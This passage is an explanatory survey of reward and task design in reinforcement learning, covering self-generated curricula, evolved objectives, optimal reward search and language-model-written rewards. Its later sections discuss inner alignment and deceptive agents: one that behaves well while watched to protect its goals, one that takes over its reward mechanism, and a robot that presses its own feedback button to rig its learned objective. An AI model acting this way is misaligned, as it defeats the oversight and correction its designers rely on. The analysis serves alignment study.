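The agent learns from its own attempts through GRPO. The generator learns by imitating its own past tasks, weighted in proportion to $e^{R_{\text{env}}}$ so that tasks with higher reward count more. The program leaves out every batch whose success rate is more than 0.1 from the target, so the remaining rates all lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With $\beta = 4$, the largest weight would be only about 4% more than the smallest. Unless $\beta$ is large, the cut-off probably influences the generator more than the weighting does.

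Guo and colleagues justify the target of 0.5 with a short calculation. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability $p$, earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and subtracts its average reward $p$ before updating. The multiplier on its policy gradient is then $1-p$ after a success and $-p$ after a failure, and its average square is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

This is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. It is about 0.05 at $p = 0.05$ and zero at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$.

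During training, the agent's success rate on generated tasks rose from 13.8% and then mostly stayed between 40% and 60%. The average answer grew from 137 to 204 tokens by the sixth round, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the tasks were getting harder. This evidence is indirect, since answers can get longer without the tasks getting harder.

Better evidence comes from existing benchmarks, where the tasks didn't come from the generator:

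| Benchmark | Original model | After GenEnv |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household instructions) | 14.2 | 54.5 |
| BFCL (software tools) | 7.0 | 41.8 |
| API-Bank (software tools) | 61.6 | 79.1 |
| Bamboogle (multi-step questions) | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| TravelPlanner (trip planning) | 14.3 | 16.6 |
| Average | 33.0 | 53.6 |

The ALFWorld figures are for single steps, not whole household tasks. The table also doesn't separate the effect of adjusting difficulty from that of training in general. To separate them, Guo and colleagues compared GenEnv with a version that generated new tasks every round but never trained the generator, and they report that GenEnv did 12.3% better. They also trained an agent on a fixed collection of tasks from a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 3.3 times as much synthetic data as GenEnv, this agent scored 0.438 on a validation set for BFCL, while GenEnv scored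 0.458. Adjusting the difficulty therefore seems to help, but GenEnv's advantage in the last comparison is much smaller than the table might suggest.

### A model that sets its own problems

The generator and the agent can also be the same model. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a language model with 3 billion parameters writes problems in one role and solves them in another. For programming problems, the model also writes tests. It earns a reward of 1 for writing a problem if its own solution passes some of the tests but not all of them, and 0 otherwise. When it has no reliable way to check an answer, the model answers the question several times and treats the most common answer as correct.

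The trained model got 94.8% of the questions right on one test set and 60.0% on another. A model rewarded only for the format of its answers got 82.6% (with an uncertainty of about 8 percentage points) and 55.3%. Learning the expected format may therefore explain part of the improvement, but solving self-made problems seems to have helped too. The majority rule remains a weak point, because if most of the answers contain the same mistake, training makes that mistake more common.

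Researchers have tried other rewards for the problem-writing role. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) rewards this role more when the solver scores lower. This reward alone would favour impossible problems or meaningless text, so the method also penalises moving too far from the original model. *Absolute Zero* (2025) bases the reward on how much the model is expected to improve by solving the problem.

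### When every proposed task fails

A generator that learns from the agent's success rate can have a bootstrap problem of its own. Suppose a generator for the corridor starts by proposing only distances between 15 and 20. Even from 15, an untrained robot succeeds about once in 33,000 trials. Almost every batch therefore has a success rate of zero, and the GenEnv formula gives every such batch the same reward, $e^{-\beta/4}$, so the generator can't learn from these rewards that 15 is closer to the right difficulty than 20. A batch in which the robot always succeeds also earns this reward, so the generator can't learn from the reward alone whether to make the tasks easier or harder.

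GenEnv's cut-off makes the problem worse for the generator by excluding all these batches from the update. The self-questioning model would receive zero reward for each of its problems. In both cases, the agent has no successes to learn from, and the generator gets no signal to propose anything different.

GenEnv avoided this because its agent already succeeded on 13.8% of the generated tasks at the start. At that rate, about 4% of batches of ten equally difficult tasks would have had the four to six successes needed to get past the cut-off. At an initial success rate of 1%, only about two batches in a million would have.

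One solution is to start with a task that is almost certainly easy enough for the agent to begin learning. POET began on flat ground and rewarded every step forward, so even an untrained agent had something to improve. POET's course generator doesn't learn, so it doesn't need a training signal. If the agents fail on all 512 new courses, POET rejects those courses, keeps training on the old ones and tries again later. But the designers still had to know that flat ground was easier than stairs, and the designer of a less familiar task might not know which version of it is easy.

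Drawing tasks evenly from the whole range requires less knowledge, but it works only if easy tasks make up a reasonable share of that range. That share shrinks with each additional setting that has to be easy. For a single corridor, the robot's success rate was 1 in 20. If it had to get through three corridors in a row, with the distance in each drawn separately, the rate would be $(1/20)^3$, or 1 in 8,000.

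Another option is to act first and write the task afterwards. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model explore a software environment without a goal. It then writes a request that the model's actions would have satisfied and keeps those actions as a reference solution. An agent repeats them to check that the task is possible. The model may still fail the task when it sees only the request, but at least one solution exists. This method supplies possible tasks even if the model would fail every task invented in advance. But it can't supply tasks that require something the model never came across while exploring. In the corridor, a robot that wandered in from the entrance would mostly produce tasks about reaching the first few choices.

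### Mastering tasks that nobody wanted

An agent can also become very good at generated tasks without getting better at the task its designer cares about. In the worst case, the generator produces tasks from which the agent learns nothing. Suppose the task is to guess a coin toss. The agent is right half the time, so the GenEnv formula gives the generator its maximum reward of 1, however long training continues.

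The argument for a success rate of 0.5 doesn't exclude tasks like guessing a coin flip, because it is based on the size of the agent's updates, not on whether they improve the agent. Guessing heads earns the same on average as guessing tails, so the updates are large but cancel out. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes another system, R-Zero, that rewards its generator only for the solver's uncertainty, which could favour coin flips for the same reason.

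A reward for expected improvement, as in *Absolute Zero*, should exclude the task of guessing a fair coin flip if the estimate of improvement is good. Zong and colleagues also describe methods that choose tasks on which the agent does worse than a stronger reference agent. These methods would not choose the coin task, because no agent can do better than chance at it, but they require a reference agent that is already better at the useful tasks.

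Even tasks that teach something can teach the wrong thing, as when the two-branch graphs taught the model a shortcut that failed on the hard ones. One way to address this is to keep the generator close to *anchor tasks* that people have chosen. GenEnv's generator often writes variations of existing tasks, and its training includes a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. The agent also continues to practise on the original data. The model improved by 40 percentage points on ALFWorld but by only about 2 on TravelPlanner, which suggests that this approach works better for some purposes than for others.

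Another approach uses *minimum criteria*. Wang and colleagues describe a predecessor of POET that evolved mazes along with robots to solve them. A maze could reproduce only if at least one robot had solved it, and a robot could reproduce only if it had solved at least one maze. This removed impossible mazes, but also mazes that the current robots could have solved after a little training. POET's lower limit of 50 allows such tasks, since an agent can score 50 without finishing the course. Minimum criteria solve the coin-toss problem well only if they also measure learning. They don't solve the problem of irrelevant tasks, because neither system's criteria depend on which maze or course a person wants solved.

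People can also specify the target more directly. Zhai and colleagues distinguish the distribution of tasks on which users will eventually judge the agent, $p_{\text{target}}$, from the distribution of tasks the system generates, $p_{\text{train}}$. They hope that a policy that does well on the generated tasks will also do well on the target tasks. To bring the two distributions closer, users describe the environment's main objects and operations and state the difficulty and style of task they prefer. If the designer has one hard task in mind, a program can choose intermediate tasks that lead towards it. Zong and colleagues describe a method called PORTAL that does this.

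There is some evidence that useful skills can carry over without any of this guidance. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) trained one model to write small computer programs and another to predict the data those programs produced. Although neither model saw natural data during training, the predictor got better at predicting several natural datasets, and the improvement followed a regular trend as computing increased. Cowsik and Dolev call this a proof of concept, and better predictions across many kinds of data don't show that an agent would learn a specific skill, such as reaching the end of a particular corridor.

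The objection therefore seems most serious for a designer with a single task in mind, because the generator can spend most of its time on other tasks. It matters less when the aim is a broad range of abilities. In either case, GenEnv's success rate on generated tasks can't be used to tell whether the agent is learning anything useful, because it would stay near 50% regardless. To find out, the designer has to test the agent regularly on tasks that didn't come from the generator.

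### Evolving the objective function instead

A designer who doesn't want the task to drift can keep it fixed and change the way the program scores attempts at it. Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019), in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, tried this on two mazes in which distance to the goal was a misleading score. They evolved a population of 200 robot controllers alongside a population of 200 objective functions. Each objective function consisted of two numbers between 0 and 1, $a$ and $b$, and gave a controller the score

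$$O(S) = a \cdot \frac{1}{\text{distance to goal}} + b \cdot \text{novelty},$$

where the distance is measured from the robot's final position and the novelty is calculated as in novelty search. All 200 functions scored every controller, and the controller's fitness was the highest of these scores. The objective functions themselves reproduced according to how much their two numbers differed from those of other functions. The performance of the controllers had no effect on them.

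A run succeeded if a robot got within two squares of the goal. After seeing SAFE's results, Sipper and colleagues also tested a version with fixed, equal weights.

| Method | Successes in maze 1 (500 runs) | Successes in maze 2 (500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal only | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty only | 322 | 10 |
| SAFE | 328 | 17 |
| Distance and novelty with fixed, equal weights | 307 | 17 |
| Random search | 9 | 0 |

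SAFE did far better than distance alone, but about as well as novelty search. The difference of seven runs in the second maze could easily be due to chance. Fixed weights also did about as well, so there is no sign that evolving the objective function helped.

The way SAFE calculates fitness probably explains this. Suppose a robot ends up 10 squares from the goal, so that the first term is 0.1, and its novelty is 4. An objective function with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$ gives it 1.29, while one with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.95$ gives it 3.82. Because the highest score counts, functions with a large $b$ will usually set the fitness. In the successful runs, the average $b$ was 0.99 in the first maze and 0.98 in the second. SAFE was therefore close to novelty search with a small bonus for ending near the goal.

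SAFE isn't really co-evolution by the definition that Zong and colleagues use, because the controllers have no influence on the objective functions. Sipper and colleagues had first tried to give the controllers that influence by scoring each objective function on how closely its ratings of the controllers matched the controllers' distance from the goal. The robots got stuck in the same dead ends as before, because distance to the goal was as misleading for choosing an objective function as it had been for choosing a robot.

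## Using an outer system to choose the agent's reward

In SAFE, the objective functions reproduced regardless of how well the robots did. An outer system can instead choose reward functions by their results. It gives the robot a reward function, lets the robot learn from it, and then scores the robot on the designer's objective. If the score is good, the outer system keeps that reward function or tries small changes to it. The robot doesn't need access to the designer's objective. In the corridor, the outer system might count how often the robot reaches the far end, while the robot earns its reward for entering places it hasn't seen before.

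### The optimal reward problem

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg developed this idea in several papers around 2010. Designers usually give an agent their own objective as its reward. Singh and the others treated the reward as a free choice and looked for the one that would lead a particular agent to the best results. Sorg and colleagues write this *optimal reward problem* as

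$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \lim_{N\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N} R_O(s_t)\;\Big|\;R(\cdot\,;\theta)\right].$$

Here $R_O$ is the designer's objective, measured at every step, and $R(\cdot\,;\theta)$ is the reward that the agent tries to earn, specified by the numbers $\theta$. The agent's reward affects the sum only through the states $s_t$ that the agent reaches while pursuing it, so the best $\theta$ depends on how the agent learns and plans.

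Their foraging task shows why the best reward can differ from the objective. A simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid, where each row is a dead-end corridor. There is a worm at the far end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so $R_O$ is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise.

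The worm is never more than six steps away, so a bird that plans six steps ahead can always find a plan that ends in a meal, and it needs only the designer's own reward. A bird that plans only three steps ahead often finds that every plan earns zero reward, so it moves at random. This bird would do better with a small extra reward for visiting places it hasn't been recently, because that would draw it out of the corridor where it has just eaten.

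Potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but a solution to the optimal reward problem may change it. Sorg and colleagues found that the best reward for a limited agent often leads to different behaviour than the designer's reward would eventually produce. The extra reward makes up for a weakness in the agent, so an agent without that weakness may not need it.

### Improving the reward by gradient ascent

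Early work on the problem tried out large numbers of reward functions one by one. Sorg and colleagues introduced a faster method, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), which improves the reward while the agent is using it. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It scores each action $a$ by planning $d$ steps ahead with the current reward. If $o$ is what the agent observes now and $T$ is its model of what follows, the score is

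$$Q^d(o,a) = R(o,a;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o'\mid o,a)\,\max_b Q^{d-1}(o',b),$$

   with $Q^0 = R$.

2. It picks an action with probability $\mu(a)$, which is proportional to $e^{\tau Q^d(o,a)}$. A larger $\tau$ makes it favour the highest score more strongly.

3. It observes the designer's reward $r$ and updates a running record $z$ and the reward's parameters:

$$z \leftarrow \beta z + \nabla_\theta \log \mu(a), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, z.$$

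The record $z$ contains the changes to the reward that would have made the agent's recent actions more likely, and $\beta$ makes older actions count for less. The update resembles REINFORCE, except that it changes the reward instead of changing the policy directly. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, so a different reward produces a different policy. (The general method also has a term that keeps the parameters small, but the experiments set it to zero.)

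For example, suppose the bird is choosing between two plans that differ only in where they lead. One leads to a square it last visited 10 steps ago, the other to a square it last visited 2 steps ago. Sorg and colleagues describe a square by $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the last visit, so the squares have values of 0.9 and 0.5. Let $w$ be the weight of this feature in the reward, and ignore the discount. With $w = 0$, the bird picks each plan half the time. With $w = 0.05$ and the experiments' value of $\tau = 100$, the two scores differ by 0.02 and the bird picks the less familiar square about 88% of the time.

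PGRD increases $w$ if the bird picks the less familiar square and soon eats a worm, and reduces $w$ if it eats after picking the familiar one. New worms never appear where the last one was, so the increases should outweigh the reductions even if nobody tells the program that curiosity is useful here.

In the main experiment, each bird began with the designer's reward and learned its model of the grid as it acted. Over 5,000 steps, Sorg and colleagues compared birds whose reward changed with birds whose reward stayed fixed, averaging each result over 130 trials. With six steps of planning, changing the reward made no difference, as expected. At every shorter planning depth, the birds whose reward changed ate significantly more worms. Both groups were learning the model, so a better model can't explain the difference.

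The experiment used two forms of the reward. The first had a separate number for each combination of the bird's position, the worm's position and the action, which made 135 numbers. With this reward, birds approached the best possible rate of eating however many steps ahead they planned. The second had four numbers, including weights for how recently the bird had visited a square and taken an action there. Birds that planned three to five steps ahead reached the best rate faster with the four-number reward, but birds that planned fewer than three steps ahead never reached that rate with it. A compact reward can therefore speed up learning if the agent can plan well enough to use it.

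Another experiment gave the birds a wrong model, in which there were no walls between the corridors. With the 135-number reward, they still reached the best rate in the end, but learning took more than ten times as long. The reward could correct for the planner's errors because it had a separate number for every situation. For any set of action scores $C$ that would make the bird behave well, the designer can set

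$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o'\mid o,a)\,\max_{b} C(o',b),$$

and a planner that looks ahead without limit will arrive at exactly the scores $C$, however bad its model $T$ is. But such a reward no longer describes which outcomes are good. It encodes a policy along with corrections for a particular planner, and it would probably misdirect an agent with a better model.

Sorg and colleagues tried different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on the task itself and chose the ones that worked best for each planning depth. The 5,000 steps don't include those trials, so a designer who had to find the values would need many more steps.

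### Evolution as the outer system

Animals learn during their lives, but natural selection determines much of what they find rewarding. Genes spread when they make useful experiences pleasant, because the animals that carry them tend to leave more offspring. The reward changes between generations, and each animal learns from the reward it was born with.

In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) imitated this arrangement but replaced random mutation with a gradient. A simulated agent learned from a fixed reward for a whole lifetime, and the environment then provided a fitness score. The program worked backwards through the lifetime to calculate how a small change in the reward for each state would have changed what the agent learned, and therefore how it acted and how fit it was.

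In Dabney and Barto's first task, the agent had to find a goal in a small building with three rooms. The program started with random negative rewards, and after 25 rounds of changes its reward worked as well as a shaping reward based on the exact value of each state. To calculate those values, Dabney and Barto first had to solve the task, which took 200,000 steps. But if each lifetime lasted 70,000 steps, as in their tests, the 25 rounds took 1.75 million.

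In the second task, the locations of food and water changed from one lifetime to the next. A route that led to food in one lifetime could lead to an empty corner in the next, so passing on the policy would have been of little use. The reward was still useful, because being fed was good wherever the food was. After more than 100 rounds, which took minutes of computing, the program's reward did almost as well as a hand-written reward and the best reward found by exhaustive search.

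Evolution can also change a robot's controller directly, without the robot learning during its life. The designer then has to decide how to combine the demands of survival with those of the job, because the robot must keep its battery charged and also do useful work. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, rely on the environment to select for survival and use a score to select for usefulness.

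The simulation had 100 e-pucks, the same type of robot as in the rescue experiment, in an arena with obstacles and 300 coloured pucks. Each robot drove around for 2,000 steps, sending a copy of its controller to any inactive robot within about nine body lengths. It then stood still for 200 steps and received controllers from passing robots. Finally, it chose one of them, changed it slightly at random and started again. A robot that stayed in one place while active met few others and spread few copies of its controller, so the process favoured controllers that kept robots moving, even though movement was not scored.

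To make the robots useful, Haasdijk and colleagues sent each copy of a controller with a count of the pucks that the controller had collected. A robot was more likely to choose a controller with a high count. In a control experiment, the robots chose at random from the controllers they had received.

In 64 runs of a million steps each, the robots collected few pucks for about the first 100,000 steps, then rapidly improved. The control robots collected far fewer. In both experiments, the robots eventually passed on about 40 controllers per 1,000 steps, so selecting for pucks didn't reduce the controllers' ability to spread. Controllers that travelled further began to leave more offspring, and almost immediately afterwards, so did those that collected more pucks. Survival may have helped to solve the bootstrap problem, since robots that move around run into pucks by accident, and selection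 can then favour those that collect more.

However, the job and survival didn't conflict much in this arena, because a robot had to travel to collect pucks. Haasdijk and colleagues say they therefore can't separate the two pressures. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the job required robots to stay still or take risks.

The researchers also wanted the robots to collect both colours, so they made the rarer colour worth more. If the controllers that a robot received had collected 30 green pucks and 10 red ones, each red puck would count three times as much as a green one. The adjustment made no significant difference at first. But when the researchers made robots faster if they specialised in one colour, most populations without the adjustment ended up collecting almost only green or almost only red. Populations with it collected similar amounts of both, except when the advantage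 of specialising was very large.

### Innate drives and salt-starved rats

An outer system can also prepare an agent for situations it has never been in. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) showed this with rats. From time to time, a small metal lever came out of the wall of a rat's cage, along with a sound. Eight seconds later, as the lever went back in, a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats soon learned to avoid the lever, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

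The researchers then injected the rats with chemicals that made their bodies react as if they were severely short of salt. When the lever next appeared, without any salt water, the rats ran to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. Until then, they had found intensely salty water disgusting every time they tasted it, and they had never received anything good from the lever.

Ordinary learning from rewards can't explain this. In the update rule from the opening section, the value of a state changes only after the agent visits it and observes what follows. All of the rats' visits to the lever had ended badly, so its value should have stayed negative at least until a rat tasted salt in its new condition.

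Steven Byrnes, who studies the neuroscience of motivation for clues about controlling future AI, explains the result in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). He divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has genetically built circuits that supply the *innate drives*, such as the rule that salt is good for an animal that is short of it. These circuits can't contain anything about levers, because no rat's ancestors ever saw one. But the learning part had learned that the lever meant salt, so it sent the steering part the prediction "salt is coming". The steering part had previously responded to this prediction with disgust, but after the injection it responded with something like a reward.

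Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, give a simple mathematical version of this idea. The animal learns a separate value $V_i$ for each type of outcome, such as food, water or salt, and adds them up according to its current needs $m_i$:

$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s).$$

Suppose one lever predicts juice and another predicts salt, and each has a value of 1 for its own outcome and 0 for the other. If a well-fed rat has a need of 1 for juice and −1 for salt, the levers are worth 1 and −1. If the injection raises the need for salt to 2, the salt lever is immediately worth 2, and the rat prefers it to the juice lever without learning anything new. Their model reproduces the rats' sudden change in preference. They also found that individual dopamine neurons responded more to some types of reward than to others, as the model predicts, but the data came from only 19 neurons in one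 monkey.

Other experiments show how limited this ability is. Byrnes describes one by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever. These rats had to learn from experience what the drink was worth to them when they were thirsty.

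Byrnes suspects that timing mainly explains the difference. The salt arrived as soon as the first lever went back into the wall, whereas the rats in the second experiment had to press a lever, walk to a feeder and open a flap. He thinks the predictions that reach the steering part fade within a few seconds or steps. Observations from the same research support this idea. Rats that had learned to press the lever while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but rarely opened the flap to get the food.

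A third experiment is even more relevant to learning by acting. In Byrnes's simplified account, a cage had two doors, one leading to salt water and the other to plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the other door opened by itself from time to time. For the rest, it was the other way round. The researchers then made the rats short of salt, sealed the doors and disconnected the lever. The lack of salt made the rats more active, but those whose lever had opened the salt-water door pressed it no more often than the others.

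The salt-starved rats therefore disprove the claim that an animal can't value something until it has acted and received a reward for it. The original experiment doesn't show that the rats knew how to get salt, because the lever they gnawed had never responded to anything they did. Byrnes first called the behaviour a foresighted plan, in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), but he later withdrew much of that essay and pointed out this fact about the lever.

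The rats also needed experience to learn that the lever predicted salt. Only the value they placed on salt required no experience of their own, and even that probably came from trial and error in the outer system, where many earlier animals lived or died depending on how they responded to a salt shortage.

Byrnes also mentions the possibility that the rats had occasionally been slightly short of salt, had enjoyed slightly salty food, and had generalised from that. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* says that laboratory animals almost never experience a sodium deficiency because their food contains plenty of salt, which makes this explanation less likely. Byrnes doesn't favour it, but he thinks it is worth testing.

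### Language models that write rewards

A robot's designer doesn't have millions of generations to find a good reward, but can now start from better guesses. Language models can write reward functions as code, drawing on what people have written about physics, robots and programming.

In 2023, Ma, Liang and colleagues showed with *Eureka* how well this could work. They gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the code of a simulated environment and a short description of the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the program trained a robot with each. A separate score, written by people, measured how well each robot did the task. GPT-4 then received the best reward function and a record of how the value of each of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. A search had five such rounds.

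Eureka's rewards beat human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Many of its rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few that worked better than the human ones correlated negatively with them. If the best reward depends on the details of the agent and its training, a person's idea of what the robot should value may well be a poor guide to choosing that reward.

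One weakness of this approach is that a language model has to choose both the terms of the reward and their weights. In 2025, Pengyi Li, Jianye Hao and colleagues separated these choices in a system called R*. A language model proposes and recombines the terms, then the system adjusts the weights by comparing stretches of the robot's behaviour. They report that on robot-control tasks, R* produced better rewards than earlier methods and human designers did.

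EvoRS, the 2026 system that revises the scoring of a language model's answers, applies a similar idea within a single training run. On roleplay, its final scoring rules were much less effective when a new model trained with them from the start. One explanation, based on the optimal reward problem, is that an agent changes as it learns, so the best reward for a beginner may not be best for an expert.

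All these systems still need somebody to supply the outer score. This can be easier than writing a reward, because the score only has to rank trained robots, not guide an untrained robot through each step of learning. But a mistake in the score affects the whole search. If the score for a walking robot measures only speed, the outer system will favour rewards that teach the robot to throw itself forward, and a better language model will find such rewards sooner.

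### Moving the search up a level

The outer system can face the same bootstrap problem, because it has to measure results too. If it counts only arrivals at the far end of the corridor, and no robot arrives, all the reward functions get the same score. In PGRD, $r$ is then zero at every step, so the reward never changes. The bird avoided this because its grid was so small that it sometimes found worms by accident.

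In Dabney and Barto's food and water task, some lifetimes produced no fitness, so the outer system couldn't calculate a gradient from them. It took a partly random step instead, lowering the reward most for whatever the agent had done most often, so that the next agent was likely to behave differently. This is a crude form of novelty search, which looks for unfamiliar behaviour directly. Both methods are useful when fitness can't guide the search.

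The outer search also multiplies the number of trials. One Eureka search trains 80 robots, and each may need millions of simulated steps. This would rarely be practical on a physical robot, where a single training run can take days.

Searching for a reward function may be faster than searching directly for a policy, because there may be far fewer reward functions to try. Suppose that one in 100 of the candidate reward functions for the corridor rewards the robot for each correct choice. With that function, a robot that keeps every correct choice needs about 21 trials to reach the end, because it makes one wrong guess on average at each of the 20 points. If the outer system allows 1,000 trials for each candidate, it will find a good reward function after about 100,000 trials on average, a tenth of the million or so that a random robot needs for its first success. The robot could also use the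 same reward function to learn a second corridor with different correct turns in about 21 more trials, even though its old policy would be useless there.

This calculation depends on the list of candidate rewards. If only one in 100,000 were any good, the search would take 100 million trials, and it would be better to let the robot guess. The search saves trials because the designer or the language model already knows something about which rewards are likely to work. An outer system can use that knowledge, or reuse it across many tasks, but can't replace it. For a task that won't be repeated, the search may not be worthwhile unless the reward can improve during the agent's only lifetime, as it does in PGRD.

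### When the agent pursues something else

The other objection, made in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), is that an agent may not end up pursuing the reward the outer system chose. Training selects a program because it scores well. If that program works by searching for actions that meet some goal, its goal only has to produce good scores during training and may differ from the one the designers used to select it. Evolution is the usual example. It selected people for leaving descendants, but people care about food, sex and company, and many use contraception.

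*The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2022, revised in 2026) applies the same distinction to agents that learn throughout their lives. *Outer alignment* means that the reward matches what the designer wants. *Inner alignment* means that the agent's estimates of how good its plans are match the reward those plans would bring. An agent can fail in either way. Hubinger and colleagues use the terms a little differently, for the match between a selection process and the goals of the program it produces.

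The second failure can occur even if the reward is perfect. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a charger, and in all the training rooms the charger is next to the door. A robot that has learned to value doors earns as much as one that has learned to value chargers. The difference appears only in a room where the charger is not next to the door. In a more worrying example from Byrnes, an evaluator can punish only the lies it notices, so the agent can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying.

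The outer systems in this section have a partial defence, because they score what the agent does and don't assume that it pursues its reward. If a reward for reaching chargers produces a robot that goes to doors, and the outer system tests the robot in rooms where the chargers are away from the doors, that reward gets a low score and the search tries another. In PGRD, the reward may even be deliberately misleading, as long as the bird eats. But this defence works only in situations that the outer system tests.

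Designers do much the same by hand when they train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. Byrnes agrees that this works today, but expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction. Such an agent could protect its goals by behaving well while people were watching. His prediction is about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, and he bases it on theory and analogies with the brain. He also thinks current language models are less prone to this problem because they learn most of their abilities by imitating people.

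Another reply is to let the reward depend on what the agent is thinking as well as what it does. In Byrnes's account, the rats' brains do this, because the steering part responds to the expectation of salt before any salt arrives. A designer could try to build a monitor that reads an agent's plans and lowers the reward when the agent plans to deceive. Byrnes considers this direction promising, but he expects many versions to fail and doesn't claim to have one that works.

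It isn't clear that a designer should want an agent to match its reward perfectly. An agent that predicts its reward with complete accuracy will see that it could get the most reward by taking control of the mechanism that issues it. An agent that predicts its reward less accurately might never consider this, but by definition its inner alignment is worse. Byrnes concludes that designers should judge any change to the agent's values by whether it brings them closer to what the designer intended, even if the change makes the agent worse at predicting its reward.

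People often act against their own reward in this sense. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug, even though it would feel good, because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, to change their own reward to fit their values. These are sensible decisions for a person, but if a designer relies on the reward to correct an agent's values, an agent that acted this way could avoid the correction or alter the reward itself.

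## When the objective itself must be learned by acting

The outer systems in the previous section could score a trained robot because somebody had written down what counted as success. When nobody has, the robot must act to gather evidence, such as a person's answers, and work out from it which reward is right. If the robot is also trying to maximize its reward, some answers will let it earn more than others, and it may be able to influence which one it gets.

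### Asking for an answer or forcing one

In an invented example, a robot works for an owner who is equally likely to want the floor swept (reward A) or the tools sharpened (reward B). The robot is better at sweeping, so it can earn at most 10 under A and 2 under B, and doing the wrong job earns 0. The owner will answer by pressing button A or button B, but the robot can also press A itself, and it treats whichever button is pressed as final.

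If it asks, it expects to earn

$$\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 2 = 6.$$

If the robot presses A, it becomes certain that A is right, sweeps the floor and expects to earn 10. A robot that maximises the reward it expects to end up with will therefore press the button, even though doing so gives it no information about what the owner wants. By the owner's standards, sweeping without asking is worth 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, or 5 on average, less than the 6 from asking.

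A robot that asks will end up certain of A half the time and certain of B half the time, so the probability it gives A will average 1/2. A robot that presses the button will give A a probability of 1. Genuine evidence can't shift the average like this. Someone about to read a thermometer can't expect the reading to make them more confident, on average, that it is hot outside. If they expected that, they should already be more confident.

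### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues analysed this problem for agents in general. Their agent takes $n$ actions and observes something after each one, which produces a complete history $h_n$. A *learning process* $\rho$ is a rule that gives each possible reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ after each history. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\xi$ is its initial belief about what kind of environment it is in, the agent tries to maximise

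$$V = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n).$$

The history affects both the reward that each reward function assigns and the probability of each function. The agent can therefore increase $V$ by doing a job well or by making an easier job more likely to count as the right one.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change the reward function it should expect to end up with. Let $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$ be the average reward function after a history, weighted by probability. Starting from any partial history $h_m$, the sum

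$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

must then be the same for every policy. In the workshop, asking gives $\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 B$ and pressing the button gives $A$, so the process is riggable.

A stricter condition is that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

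$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because whatever the agent does, its average belief about the environment after learning equals its belief before.

The reverse isn't always true. In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine earns 1. The kind of learning this is depends on what the child believes about the parents.

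| The child's belief | Kind of learning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent's answer is an independent even chance | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are the same with both parents, but the answers may differ |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Choosing a parent means choosing a career |

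Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one that has the same average reward function after every history, as long as they may enlarge the set of possible environments. Both processes therefore lead to the same best behaviour. But the construction can give an agent a reward function that it cannot influence and that no designer would have chosen. In the example of the independent parents, if both would say "banker", the right reward becomes 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

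### What these agents do

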